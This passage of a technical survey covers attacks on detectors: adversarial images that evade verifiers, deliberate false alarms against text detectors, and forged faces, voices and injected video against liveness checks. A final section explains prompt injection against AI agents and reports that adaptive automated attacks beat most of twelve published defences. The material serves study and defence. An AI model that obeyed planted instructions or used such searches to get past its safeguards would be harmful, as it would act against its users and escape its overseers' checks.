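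The table gives the AUROC and then the bypass rate when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255. The bypass rates are shares of the 1,000 successful attacks, averaged over three training runs. The thresholds were set to give a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.027; 99.4% | 0.091; 97.2% | 0.016; 99.9% |
| Energy | 0.019; 99.3% | 0.070; 97.0% | 0.012; 99.9% |
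| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.006; 100% | 0.162; 97.0% | 0.118; 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.030; 98.0% | 0.083; 98.6% | 0.370; 100% |
| New verifier | 0.791; 57.2% | 0.808; 56.9% | 0.799; 51.3% |

An AUROC near zero, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, means that the attacks made altered images look *less* suspicious than genuine ones. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, the altered image had the higher suspicion score in only about six of every 1,000 random pairs of one altered and one genuine image. The defender could instead flag images with unusually low scores, which would turn an AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994. But an attacker who knew the new rule could stop lowering the score once it reached the middle of the genuine range, and then neither rule would work.

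An attacker can evade a detector completely without pushing its AUROC that low. On STL-10, the classifier trained on activations had an AUROC of 0.37 but missed every attack, because all of them scored below its threshold.

#### Detection and bypass rates that do not add up

On CIFAR-10, the verifier's detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 38.8%, and its bypass rate was 57.2%. The two rates should add up to 100% at a single threshold, but they add up to 96%.

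Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not explain the gap, but the two figures probably come from different thresholds. The bypass rate depends on the verifier's separate thresholds for each class, while a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate usually comes from the ROC curve, which uses one threshold for all classes. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the common threshold is 0.8. If the classifier labels an attack "cat" and the attack scores 0.7, the verifier catches it with the "cat" threshold but would miss it with the common one. If this explanation is right, the verifier as deployed caught 42.8% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, not 38.8%.

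#### Where the verifier's advantage came from

The verifier is a copy of the main classifier with further training. At each step, the researchers altered a training image so that it fooled the main classifier, made the verifier less sure of the true label, and produced activations typical of the wrong class. They then trained the verifier to give the true label anyway.

This training accounts for nearly all the improvement. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out in one comparison on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8% and the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. A second model therefore offers little protection unless it is trained against attacks on both models. Imitating the activations of the wrong class did not help detection. Leaving out that part of the method lowered the average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on unaltered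 images.

Two other attacks with the same limit on the change to each pixel value had almost the same bypass rates as the attack used in training. Both are closely related to the training attack, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far count them as unseen. One is an improved version of it, and the other finishes with 80 steps of the original method.

A fourth attack, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, limited the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 3 and gave very different results. It bypassed the verifier in 95.6% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 2.7%, lower than if the verifier had flagged 5% of all images at random, even though its AUROC was 0.645.

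Image size may explain much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7, so a limit of 3 allows a larger total change than any used to train the verifier. A full-size STL-10 photograph has 96 × 96 pixels, and the same calculation gives 5.2, so a limit of 3 allows a smaller total change than the training attack did.

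Even with its better results, the verifier would not stop a persistent attacker. If 57% of attempts bypass it, an attacker who can try a different photograph after each failure needs fewer than two attempts on average.

### Why robust detection needs robust classification

The verifier improved by learning to give the true label of an altered image, which is the task of a robust classifier. Tramèr's reduction, which turns a detector robust up to distance d into a slow classifier robust up to d/2, suggests that detectors can't easily avoid this task. The proof needs four premises:

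- The detector accepts the genuine original, and the model labels it correctly.
- No input within distance d of the original is both accepted and wrongly labelled. This has to be true of every such input, including those that no attacker has found.
- Two changes of size d/2 never add up to more than d. This holds for the usual measures of distance, but not for "looks the same to a person", since many invisible changes can add up to a visible one.
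- The new classifier can search everything within d/2 of its input for a version that the detector accepts, however long that takes.

The four-pixel classifier provides a numerical example of the proof. Its weights are (2, −3, 1, −2), so changing every pixel by ε can lower the total by at most 8ε. The genuine 7 has a total of 0.5, and the detector rejects any total within 0.4 of zero. To get an accepted "3", an attacker must lower the total by more than 0.9, which requires an ε of more than 0.1125. The detector is therefore robust on this image up to d = 0.11.

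Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by half of that, 0.055. The total falls by 0.44, to 0.06, and the detector rejects the image. The new classifier then searches all images within 0.055 per pixel of the changed image, whose totals range from −0.38 to 0.5. The detector accepts only those with totals above 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "7".

On its own, the original classifier answers "7" until the changes reach 0.0625. Rejecting uncertain images seemed to raise the protection from about 0.06 to 0.11, but the reduction turns that 0.11 into a classifier robust only up to 0.055, slightly less than the original.

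The search is easy here because a simple sum determines every answer. But on a CIFAR-10 photograph with d = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values could move by up to four 8-bit steps in either direction. That gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to d/2, a defender can build a detector that accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same answer for everything within d/2 of it. This detector accepts the original. If an altered version is within d of the original, the point halfway between them is within d/2 of both. The classifier therefore labels that point correctly, so the detector can accept the altered version only if the classifier labels it correctly too. If computing time doesn't matter, robust detection at one distance is exactly as hard as robust classification at half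 that distance.

#### Checking a claim

Most of the published detectors that Tramèr examined failed his plausibility check, because their results implied a classifier too robust to be believable. A detector that fails the check may still work, but its claimed results would amount to a breakthrough in robust classification and so need strong evidence.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes this check. On CIFAR-10, it stopped about 43% of the pixel-bounded attacks that had fooled the classifier. This result implies that a classifier could withstand changes of 4/255 on fewer than half of the photographs, which existing robust classifiers can already do. If the verifier had stopped nearly all the attacks, a weak attack would have been a more plausible explanation than a breakthrough.

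### A detector with theoretical guarantees

Kaul and colleagues claim theoretical guarantees for their detector, which rounds pixel values to prime numbers. If the detector were certain to catch every harmful alteration within some distance, Tramèr's reduction would turn it into a robust but extremely slow classifier. Kaul and colleagues do not discuss the reduction, and their theorem does not establish the reduction's second premise.

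The detector uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare an image's neighbours in the activations with its neighbours in the rounded pixels. This distance measures how badly the distances within one set match those within the other. Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to disturb the activations and the rounded pixels differently, which would change the mismatch. They prove that, with high probability, a margin τ separates the mismatch for genuine images from that for altered ones. If τ is positive and the detector can estimate the mismatch to within τ/3, a suitable threshold separates the two kinds of image.

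The assumptions do not ensure that τ is positive. Kaul and colleagues define τ as the largest of zero and two calculated gaps. If both gaps are negative, τ is zero and the theorem is true but useless.

Kaul and colleagues assume a maximum for how far an attack moves the network's activations on average. A proof that attacks are detectable would need a minimum instead. They conclude that the margin grows with the size of the attack, but their explicit formula implies the opposite. It calculates the guaranteed mismatch for altered images by subtracting the largest likely movement, so the guarantee shrinks as the attack gets larger and eventually reaches zero.

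The bounds for altered images also assume that an attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours unchanged. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the detector's premise that an altered image moves towards the wrong class in the activations and so has different neighbours there.

The theory covers only part of the detector that Kaul and colleagues tested. It deals with nearest neighbours and a single threshold, while the detector feeds six measurements into a trained classifier. Three of the six use cluster centres from the whole image collection instead of nearest neighbours. With only the three nearest-neighbour measurements, accuracy on four ordinary attacks was 62.5% to 76.2%, compared with 97% to 98% with all six. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are local and depend on their assumptions, and they leave extending them to the other measurements for future work.

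#### The secret key

The detector also relies on its secret key against adaptive attackers. For each pixel value, one secret bit determines whether the detector rounds down or up to a prime. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the detector replaces it with 0.37 or 0.41. The adaptive attackers in the tests knew the method but not the key, and averaged their objective over many possible keys. The detector's accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three image collections.

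A key can make it hard to find an image that is accepted but wrongly labelled, but such images may still exist. Tramèr's second premise requires that none exist, so even a perfect result against attackers without the key would not imply that the classifier is robust. The figures of 84% to 90% also do not apply to an attacker who has stolen the key.

The adaptive attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Its objective penalised any difference between the altered image and the original, both in the activations and in the rounded pixels, but did not include the detector's output. Because the classifier computes its answer from those activations, the penalty on changing them worked against the attackers' goal of changing the answer. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated attacks to train their verifier, they instead moved the activations towards those of the wrong class.

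### Causing false alarms on purpose

An attacker who knows a detector can also try to discredit it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website that uses a text classifier to check posts for problems such as spam or hate speech. A detector then looks for signs that somebody has altered the text to fool the classifier, and human moderators review whatever it flags. The attacker alters texts so that the detector raises an alarm even though the classifier is right. If this happens often enough, the moderators may stop trusting the detector, or the company may switch it off. The attacker can then go back to fooling the classifier.

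RedHerring removes each word from a text in turn to find the one that matters most to the classifier's answer. It then uses a language model to suggest words that could go next to that one. It inserts the first suggestion that triggers the detector without making the classifier wrong. If none does, it inserts the suggestion that changes the detector's score most and moves on to the next word. The attacker needs to see both systems' answers and confidence scores, but not their inner workings. In a line from a film review, changing "fresh" to "more fresh" was enough to make one detector 80% confident of an attack, while the classifier remained 93% confident of the correct answer.

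Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and three collections of film reviews, with three classifiers for each collection. WDR removes words one at a time and examines how the classifier's output changes. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input and checks whether the label changes. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

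| Detector | Change in the detector's accuracy | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | −38.7 | +3.0 |
| FGWS | −62.3 | +7.8 |
| UAPAD | −39.0 | +7.7 |

The classifiers became more accurate because the attack discards any word that makes a classifier wrong but keeps words that happen to correct a mistake. Short texts were easier to attack. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 57.5 points on one collection of film reviews with about 20 words each, and by 37.3 points on another with about 215 words each.

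The detector's accuracy here is the share of texts it does not flag, because Rusert treats every flag on these texts as an error. With one classifier of news articles, FGWS's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 31.5%, so the share of texts it flagged rose from 18.1% to 68.5%. Rusert lists the false-positive rate as 50.4%, which is the increase in the share flagged rather than the total. Most of the other published false-positive rates also match the increase.

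Whether these flags are false alarms depends on what the detector should find. Somebody tampered with every text, so a detector of tampering would be right to flag it. Rusert counts the flags as errors because the tampering did not fool the classifier. A moderator who sees a correct label and an alarm may well reach the same conclusion. In one study, three people judged whether somebody had altered texts to fool the classifier. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. The study had only 40 texts of each kind and did not test whether moderators lost trust in the detector over time.

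The attack would be most damaging where real attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a service with one million inputs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 950 of the 1,949 alarms were real. If somebody submitted another 5,000 texts and the detector flagged 68.5% of them, that would add 3,425 false alarms. Precision would fall from 49% to about 18%, even though the detector still caught as many real attacks.

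#### Ignoring alarms when the classifier is confident

Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts, but a new round of attacks still reduced its accuracy on short film reviews to between 11.6% and 16.4%. The original version had scored between 2.8% and 11%.

A simpler remedy worked better. The system ignores an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its answer is above a limit, on the assumption that ordinary attacks leave the classifier less certain. With a limit of about 90%, FGWS's average accuracy on altered news articles rose from 34.9% to 82.6%. Its detection rate for PWWS, an ordinary attack that replaces words with synonyms, fell from 96.8% to 88.9%, so the share of these attacks that it missed more than tripled.

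Rusert chose the limit by comparing results for RedHerring and PWWS, and neither attack was designed to exploit this rule. An attacker who knew about it could keep altering a text until the classifier was more than 90% confident of the wrong answer, and the system would then ignore the detector. Such high confidence may be harder to reach by changing words than by changing pixels, where the Carlini–Wagner attacks already produce confident wrong answers.

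## Forged faces, voices and videos

A detector of forged media can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about it. A new generator may leave different traces from the ones the detector learned to recognise, and ordinary compression may erase the traces it relies on. A forgery can also enter a system by a route the detector does not cover.

### Three ways to use a forgery

Suppose a bank's app asks each new customer for a short video of their face. A fraudster could hold up a tablet playing a video of somebody else, or wear a silicone mask. Both are presentation attacks. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the international standard for testing defences against these attacks, defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the system's operation.

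The fraudster could instead carry out an injection attack by running a virtual camera, a program that the app treats as a real camera, and feeding a deepfake into it. The injected video never passes through the phone's lens, so it shows no screen glare or mask edges and loses no quality. CEN's European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) covers attacks that replace or modify a face, fingerprint or other biometric sample before the system extracts features from it.

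A forgery can also deceive people or systems that make no biometric check. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites, among other cases, a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. Someone who later examined a recording of such a call would have only the file as evidence.

An attacker can likewise play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker to a microphone, feed it directly into a telephone call, or post it online as a leaked recording.

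### Cues and how they disappear

A system that checks for a live person can look for depth, skin texture or the edge of a tablet, and it can also provoke a response. CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, distinguishes passive checks from those that use involuntary responses, such as pupils reacting to light, and those that ask the user to blink or say random words. A random request makes it harder to use a prerecorded video, though an attacker who controls a deepfake in real time might still be able to respond. Apple's face recognition camera also randomises the order in which it captures flat images and depth maps, partly to counter digital forgeries.

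Signs that a finished recording is forged include lips that don't match the speech, impossible anatomy and faint statistical patterns left by the generator. These patterns are easy to destroy. Suppose a generator makes neighbouring pixels alternate slightly in brightness, so that a flat patch of cheek reads 120, 124, 120, 124. If a website halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, the patch becomes 122, 122 and the pattern is gone. Compression also discards small differences like these because viewers rarely notice them. Filming the recording off a screen adds the screen's grid and the camera's noise. A newer generator might leave a different pattern, such as one that repeats every three pixels, or none that the detector can recognise.

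A test can hide a detector's weaknesses if all its genuine photographs are compressed and none of its fakes are, because the detector can then score well by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a collection of millions of images. It also cites a benchmark from the identity company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

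### APCER and BPCER

The ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly classifies as genuine. Testers calculate it separately for each species of attack instrument, where a species is a set of instruments made in the same way but copying different people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as attacks.

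APCER = attacks of one species accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

The detection rate for one species is therefore 1 − APCER. The standard also defines an APCER for a given attack potential, which reflects the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. This APCER is the highest among the species available to such an attacker.

An invented test of the bank's app shows why the worst case matters. The tester makes 1,000 attacks with four instruments.

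| Instrument | Attacks | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All instruments | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

The overall detection rate is 96.4%, but fraudsters with a silicone mask succeed 60% of the time. The average is high because half of the attacks used printed photographs. That 60% success rate is the relevant worst case for the bank, unless its threat model covers only attackers who cannot obtain a silicone mask, in which case the worst case is 2%.

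The standard compares two systems tested against ten attack species. One detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. The other detects 85% of attacks from every species. The first system is worse for security unless something prevents attackers from using the tenth species.

Testers cannot rely on a representative sample of attacks. ISO/IEC point out that differences in material, age, thickness, moisture and temperature make it easy to define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint, and that testers cannot assume error rates for one set apply to another. Even for a single species, the share of attacks wrongly classified as genuine (the APCER) depends on the tester's skill. A nonzero rate shows that the fake can work, but a more experienced attacker might succeed with it more often.

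### Government tests of face checks

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. The algorithms classified stored images, with no prompts to the user. NIST counted a failure to process an image as a detected attack, which lowers APCER (the share of attacks classified as genuine) and raises BPCER (the share of genuine presentations classified as attacks).

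The table shows results for one algorithm from the company ID R&D, and the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved for each type of impersonation. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give a BPCER of 1%. They did not describe the types that most developers had trouble detecting.

| Attack | Images | APCER, ID R&D's algorithm | Lowest APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
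| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% |

ID R&D's algorithm missed none of the ordinary photographs and screens, but it missed 42% of two other types. Its overall miss rate would be about 25%, or 16% if every type had equal weight.

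With a threshold low enough to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, ID R&D's algorithm would have flagged 39.5% of genuine images. The best algorithm by this measure, from the company Aware, would have flagged 20%. Attempts to hide one's identity, for instance to enter a casino despite a ban, were even harder to detect. In that part of the test, the best algorithms missed 62% of type 4 attacks at a BPCER of 1%.

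Some algorithms relied on seeing the edge of the photograph or tablet and the attacker's hands, which were usually visible in the ordinary images. When the researchers zoomed in until these were out of view, error rates rose across the algorithms. One from Alice Biometrics went from missing no attacks to missing at least about 6%. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, presumably because the four made different mistakes.

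#### Tests with live users

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a newer test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025. It covered 12 passive systems and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the DHS threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine users rejected, but only one met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks accepted. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. This suggests that most developers of passive systems had set them to avoid inconveniencing customers.

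Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia, accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. Its checks took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's passive system.

Companies can choose which results to publicise. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware says its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and its passive system blocked every attack in class C. An operator would also need the active system's results for class C and the passive system's results for classes A and B.

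Results also vary between government tests. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that a passive system from ID R&D detected every attack in an earlier DHS test. That result is consistent with the 42% miss rates in the NIST test, because the attacks differed and the software may have too. In that DHS test, the active systems faced new attempts while the passive ones processed stored samples, as Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* explains, so the two kinds of system could not be compared fairly.

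#### Injection attacks

These APCER figures don't measure protection against injection. A system could reject every mask and screen yet accept every deepfake from a virtual camera. Ngan and colleagues excluded injection from their test but warned that on personal devices, a virtual camera can be hard to distinguish from a physical one.

Standards and tests for injection attacks have started to appear. The latest revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines added controls for injection attacks and forged media, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, now has criteria for injection detection. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) describes a private laboratory's new testing service based on the European specification. An international standard should follow in 2027. Governments still do not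 seem to have published test results for injection detection comparable to those for masks and screens.

### Deepfakes from real users

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors that did well on research datasets could recognise deepfakes that people encountered in 2024. Most of the media came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024 and the general public in September. Users uploaded suspicious files, sent links or tagged the service's bot on X. The researchers added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated.

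The collection contains 45.1 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It includes 52 languages, although 78.7% of the material is in English. The researchers removed duplicates, as well as images and videos without a photorealistic face.

Seven people labelled the files as real, fake or unknown. They searched for original footage, read fact-checkers' reports and looked for signs such as mismatched lips and speech. They excluded files labelled unknown. When they could not determine from sources whether an audio clip was fake, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. This gives commercial audio detectors an advantage, because some of the labels depend on the results of such detectors.

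#### Open-source detectors

The main comparison covers nine open-source detectors, three each for video, audio and images. Among the video detectors, FTCN analyses how a video changes over time. For audio, AASIST examines patterns across time and frequency, while RawNet2 processes the raw sound wave. Among the image detectors, UFD adds a simple classifier to CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and DistilDIRE uses a method that runs an image generator in reverse.

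The researchers compared each detector's results on the new collection with its results on the test data from its original publication. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the detectors on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the other 40%. The table gives the AUROC at each stage.

| Medium | Detector | Original test data | New collection | New collection, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
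| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The published values agree with the audio and image figures but imply a fall of about 41% for video. All these percentages understate the loss in performance, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Measured from 0.5, the detectors lost on average 89% of their advantage over chance for video, 97% for audio and 92% for images.

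Detection rates alone would have been misleading. UFD caught 99.9% of the fake images, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its precision was 63%, about the share of images that were fake. NPR caught 29%, yet the two detectors' AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.56 for UFD and 0.53 for NPR.

Fine-tuning improved audio detection the most. It did little for image detection, and the researchers attribute this largely to the small number of images available for training. The split between training and test data favours the fine-tuned detectors because both sets came from the same year and the same kinds of sources. A detector fine-tuned on 2024 material would still have to handle output from later generators.

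#### Commercial detectors and human analysts

The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, as available in December 2024. To limit costs, they ran all 22 on part of the collection, and only the top three for each medium on all of it. The table shows the best model for each medium.

| Medium | Accuracy | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% |
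| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 84% | 89% |
| Image | 82% | 0.90 | 71% | 99% |

These were the best performers among those tested, so a typical commercial product would probably do worse. Fine-tuned open-source detectors came close on video and audio. GenConViT reached 75% accuracy on video, with a slightly higher AUROC than the best commercial model, and P3 reached 86% accuracy on audio. On images, the best commercial model remained well ahead of the fine-tuned ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data.

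The image model's 99% precision depends on the share of fake images in the collection, which is about 63%. Its detection rate and precision imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%. If only one image in 100 were fake, its precision would fall to between 28% and 54%, a wide range because the published precision is rounded.

No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' minimum estimate for human analysts. They based this estimate on two labellers agreeing more than 90% of the time for each medium, but two people can agree and both be wrong. The analysts could also look for the original recording, while the detectors had only the file. The comparison supports using trained analysts with time to investigate, but it doesn't show that people can recognise deepfakes by eye.

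Each detector's results excluded the files it could not process, whereas Ngan and colleagues counted such files as detected attacks. In practice, an operator would have to decide whether to accept these files, reject them or send them to an analyst.

#### Where the detectors failed

New methods of generating fakes caused some of the errors. Before fine-tuning, two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on average on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 5.4%.

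Many video detectors assume that a fake involves the face and lasts for the whole video. Even after fine-tuning, they were about 17% less accurate when only some of the faces were fake and 35% less accurate when the manipulation affected something other than a face. Background music lowered the fine-tuned audio detectors' accuracy by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. People who make deepfakes often add music for other reasons, so they may evade detectors unintentionally.

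The collection probably contains an unusually large share of difficult files, both real and fake, because users tended to submit what they could not judge for themselves. A detector might therefore raise fewer false alarms on ordinary holiday videos than it did here, and catch a larger share of the obvious fakes that users did not submit.

### Newer generators and disguised fakes

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *DF26* (2026) tests detectors on videos from open-source generators and from commercial ones that its researchers used in March 2026. Most of the detectors did well on CDFv3, an existing video collection, but worse on the new videos. The same has happened with images. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, leading detectors performed close to chance on Chameleon, a collection of synthetic images that had deceived people.

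Commercial tools are difficult to compare because they accept different files. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) lists a tool from Incode, designed mainly for identity checks, with an accuracy of 91.1% but an AUROC of only 0.527. Deepfake Detector had an accuracy of 49.6% and an AUROC of 0.686. High accuracy is weak evidence that a tool can tell real files from fake ones if nearly all the files it accepts are real, or nearly all are fake.

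None of the drops in detector performance described so far required anyone to design a fake to evade a detector. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of image detectors, cites studies in which small adversarial changes defeated detectors that otherwise performed well. These are adaptive attacks of the kind described earlier, applied to an image that is already fake.

### Provenance records and watermarks

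People often argue that detection would be unnecessary if genuine recordings carried proof of their origin or AI tools marked everything they made. A provenance record is a digitally signed statement attached to a file that lists the device or program that made it and any later edits. If anyone changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator adds to the pixels or sound so that people or software can recognise it later.

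When such a mark is present, it can be better evidence than a suspicion score. Chandra and colleagues used watermarks to help identify videos from diffusion models. But many cameras don't sign their recordings, and a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's record. An attacker can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the watermarking step from an open-source one.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 videos are fake, and 30% of the fakes have a watermark that software can read. Of the 950 genuine videos, 10% have a valid provenance record. No fake has a valid record, and no genuine video has a watermark.

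| What the operator finds | Genuine | Fake | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not checked for marks | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| No provenance record | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| No watermark | 950 | 35 | 3.6% |
| Neither | 855 | 35 | 3.9% |

Almost nine-tenths of the videos have neither mark, and the operator has learned very little about whether those are forged. If 90% of genuine videos had a provenance record, a missing record would be much stronger evidence of forgery, but 95 of the 145 videos without one would still be genuine.

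A deceptive recording can also have a valid provenance record. If somebody points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the record will be accurate, because the camera did make the recording. Provenance is most useful when an operator can require it. A bank could refuse any video that its app cannot trace to a trusted physical camera, which would make injection much harder. The bank would still need a detector to catch a fraudster who holds a tablet playing a deepfake in front of that camera.

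## Malicious instructions to language models

A malicious instruction can be an ordinary sentence, without the traces that a forged voice may leave in a recording. "Forward the March invoices to this address" is a normal request when a user types it to an AI assistant, but an attack when a stranger has hidden it in a web page that the assistant reads. It may also be legitimate in an email from the user's accountant, if the user has told the assistant to do what the accountant asks.

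A detector whose only input is a sentence's text has to give that sentence the same score every time. If the sentence appears 1,000 times in an assistant's traffic, 990 times from users and ten times in hostile pages, the detector can either flag every copy and raise 990 false alarms, or flag none and miss ten attacks. To do better, it needs information about where the text came from, what the user wanted or what the assistant is about to do.

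Jailbreaks come from the user, while prompt injections come from an outsider. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the two usually aim at different harms. A jailbreak filter can look for requests for dangerous content, but an injection may contain only a request to delete a calendar entry, which is harmful because the user wanted to keep it. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to injections.

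### What a defence can check

An input filter reads text before the model does. Many filters are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

A second kind of defence examines how the text affects the model. One version compares the model's activations before and after it reads a web page, assuming that a planted instruction will change how the model represents its task internally. The jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC* also use a model's internal calculations. Other defences check for the effect in the model's behaviour. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action both times,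 the material probably contains an instruction.

A third kind checks each action before the agent carries it out. In DeAction, a guard model receives the user's task, the current screen, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action, and judges whether the action fits the task. If the user wants a cheap hotel, entering travel dates fits, but installing a browser extension probably doesn't.

An action check can prevent harm without identifying the text that caused the problem, and so can a model that reads a planted instruction but does not follow it. The handled-to-detected ratio does not count these successes because no detector flagged the attack.

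### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, adapting the attacks to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In the main automated attack, one language model proposed a text, the researchers ran the defended system on it, and a second model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model then used the scores and the system's responses to write new versions. An attack on a scenario counted as successful if any version worked within 800 queries. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading material that may contain planted instructions. "Fixed attack" means one standard text that comes with the benchmark. The first three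 columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
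| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test using only that model and that attack could have produced a perfect result for a defence that did nothing. PIGuard stopped the most attacks on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. PromptGuard preserved the agent's usefulness but barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. It had done much better on Meta's private benchmark, which tested jailbreaks.

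Four of the remaining five defences relied on training or on an optimised prompt. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. Automated attackers also succeeded in every test of StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which rely on similar training. They succeeded in 98% of tests of RPO, which adds an optimised warning to the prompt. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

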